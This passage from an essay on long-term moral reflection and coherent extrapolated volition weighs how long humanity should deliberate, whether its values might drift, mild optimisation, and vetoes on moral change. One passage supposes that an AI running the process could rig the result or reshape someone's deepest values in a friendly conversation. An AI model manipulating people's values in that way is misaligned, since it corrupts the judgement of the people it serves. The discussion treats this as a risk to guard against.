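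The model gives some support to this difference. If corruption destroys only a tenth of the answer's value instead of all of it, the best length of reflection in the example without resets rises from 24 to 51 years. A mistaken "stop" often rules out only one option, which is less harmful than a mistaken "do this" that could rule out everything else people might have done. So it can make sense to ask distant selves about dangers and nearer ones about what to build.

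Distant selves could still choose a future through prohibitions alone, by ruling out all the others. Yudkowsky partly addresses this by requiring more agreement to rule out a large part of the future than a small one. Later in the same essay, he has second thoughts about putting such rules into the starting procedure, because they might make a bad procedure too hard to replace. He also says he could imagine handing the world to a volition he did not understand, but he would want a reason he did understand.

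Armstrong proposes three remedies in *Values determined by "stopping" properties*. One is to penalise the process for moving too far from its starting point. Nobody can define present human values exactly, but he thinks people can say that a paperclip maximiser is very far from them, a money maximiser is quite far, and a world of recognisable humans doing recognisable things is much closer.

Another remedy is to stop any agent inside the process, such as an AI that questions people, from rigging the result. Values could still drift at random, though usually much more slowly than if an agent kept pushing them in one direction. Armstrong therefore considers this a partial remedy.

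His third option, which he trusts least, is to restrict the methods, perhaps by forbidding coercion or allowing only relaxed conversation. If designers could define "coercion" well enough for an AI, they would already have solved much of the problem. A limit that works on humans might also fail with an AI that could change someone's deepest values in a friendly chat.

The penalty needs a measure of distance between sets of values, and one reader showed why an AI can't just compare the choices people with those values would make. Suppose someone would fill the universe with simple pleasure instead of flourishing lives. Their values may be very far from ours if a unit of flourishing takes a thousand times the resources of a unit of pleasure, but if it takes a million times the resources, someone with values close to ours might make the same choice.

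Gloor describes two strategies for reflection. People with a conservative strategy protect certain convictions from change, while people with an open-minded strategy learn as much as possible and put off forming convictions. Most people fall in between, and Gloor thinks either extreme would be a mistake for nearly everybody.

Even open-minded deliberators have to commit eventually, or they will never produce an answer. If there were an objective moral truth, they could commit once they knew enough to see it. Gloor doubts there is one, and he thinks no single time to commit is right for everyone. He compares morality to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter both want to be fit, and the marathon runner makes no mistake by continuing to train for marathons after learning that sprinters exist.

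People might reasonably make up their minds about some questions before a long reflection begins. They have to make judgement calls just to set one up, such as whom to invite and whether to enhance anyone's mind. Gloor asks why people who are fit to decide such things should not also trust some of their moral convictions. Their intuitions about familiar moral problems may well be more reliable than those about how to design a series of experiments in virtual reality.

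He also points out that the world outside may be paused during the reflection, so the deliberators would have no poverty to end and no factory farms to close. People often commit to a cause because it is urgent, and without that urgency they might never commit to anything.

But Gloor thinks an open mind is clearly best for people who do not yet know what the options are. This suggests deciding how long to reflect separately for each question. A person could stop reconsidering whether torture is wrong while leaving the value of strange digital minds open for a very long time.

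### Acting mildly on an unfinished answer

The length of reflection also matters less if a civilisation avoids pushing any answer to its limit. In *Don't Over-Optimize Things*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) notes that trying to make something as good as possible can make it worse when people don't fully understand what they are aiming for. He recommends some combination of thinking harder about the aim and optimising less hard. A civilisation that expected to optimise less hard could therefore reasonably stop reflecting sooner.

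A comment under *humans reflecting on hrh* applies this to CEV. Until the extrapolation is actually complete, even a superintelligence can only predict the result, and maximising that prediction may go wrong because it is a proxy. The commenter concludes that an AI serving CEV should not be a maximiser before then.

Suppose an AI has a million options, and an imperfect estimate of human values gives the highest score to the only disastrous one. If the AI always takes the top option, it will choose the disaster. If it picks at random from the best-scoring 1 per cent, it will choose the disaster one time in 10,000. Picking at random gives up some value if the estimate is right, but the loss may be small compared with the risk it avoids.

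A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* would start with changes that almost everyone agrees are not unethical, such as ending poverty and reversing climate change. More boldly, the commenter proposes promising now that humanity will stay close to its 2026 values. If nearly everybody later holds values that people in 2026 would hate, the most likely explanation is that some all-consuming ideology has taken over.

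### Whether past societies would have kept their errors

The same commenter acknowledged the objection that if past civilisations had made such a promise, they would probably have locked in the worship of God and the obedience of wives to husbands. *A principled conservative impulse* makes the related point that many important moral truths sounded ridiculous to earlier generations. People who dismiss a view only because it sounds weird are likely to keep the mistakes that everyone around them makes.

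The objection defeats a strict promise to keep the values people held in a particular year. It does less damage to Yudkowsky's idea of distance, which depends on whether people can understand a wish, not on whether it horrifies them. A slaveholder in 1800 might have found abolition outrageous, but he could understand it, and people around him were arguing for it. If long education and argument would have persuaded him, abolition was only a medium distance away. The drawback is that bad ideas can also be easy to understand, as with Carlsmith's altruist, who could follow every page of the novel that made her an egoist.

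Yudkowsky's preference for "stop" helps too, since "stop enslaving people" is a prohibition. It may help less with neglect, such as failing to feed the poor. Many reforms can be described as either a positive step or a prohibition. Giving women the vote, for example, also means no longer turning them away from the polls.

Mild action works badly here if it means taking only steps that nearly everyone accepts. Slaveholders did not accept abolition, so a society that followed this rule in 1800 would have kept slavery. The commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* was not even sure that nearly everyone today would accept replacing factory-farmed meat with equally tasty plants. It would be better to reserve caution for steps that use up humanity's options. People who free slaves or close factory farms can still change their minds about almost everything else, which they can't do after converting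 a galaxy into something they turn out not to want.

A veto by the people who started the reflection would have blocked some improvements and some disasters. Suppose it blocks 90 per cent of harmful changes and 60 per cent of good ones, and a good change helps as much as a harmful one hurts. The veto then does more good than harm only if fewer than 60 per cent of proposed changes are good. Anyone who thinks moral change has mostly been progress should therefore reject a permanent veto this inaccurate. If people could propose a rejected change again after 30 years, a good change would get another chance, but the delay could leave someone enslaved for most of their working life.

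People could also update the values they use as a standard at the end of each stage, so that they aren't stuck with those of 2026. But if each generation compared its values only with the previous generation's, Armstrong's seven selves might pass every check. The people in charge could also compare each result with the original values, and ask for reasons that justify the whole change, not just the latest step. The Greeks would still be shocked by a future without glorious deaths in battle, but they would have to hear why their descendants had given up such deaths before deciding whether to stop.
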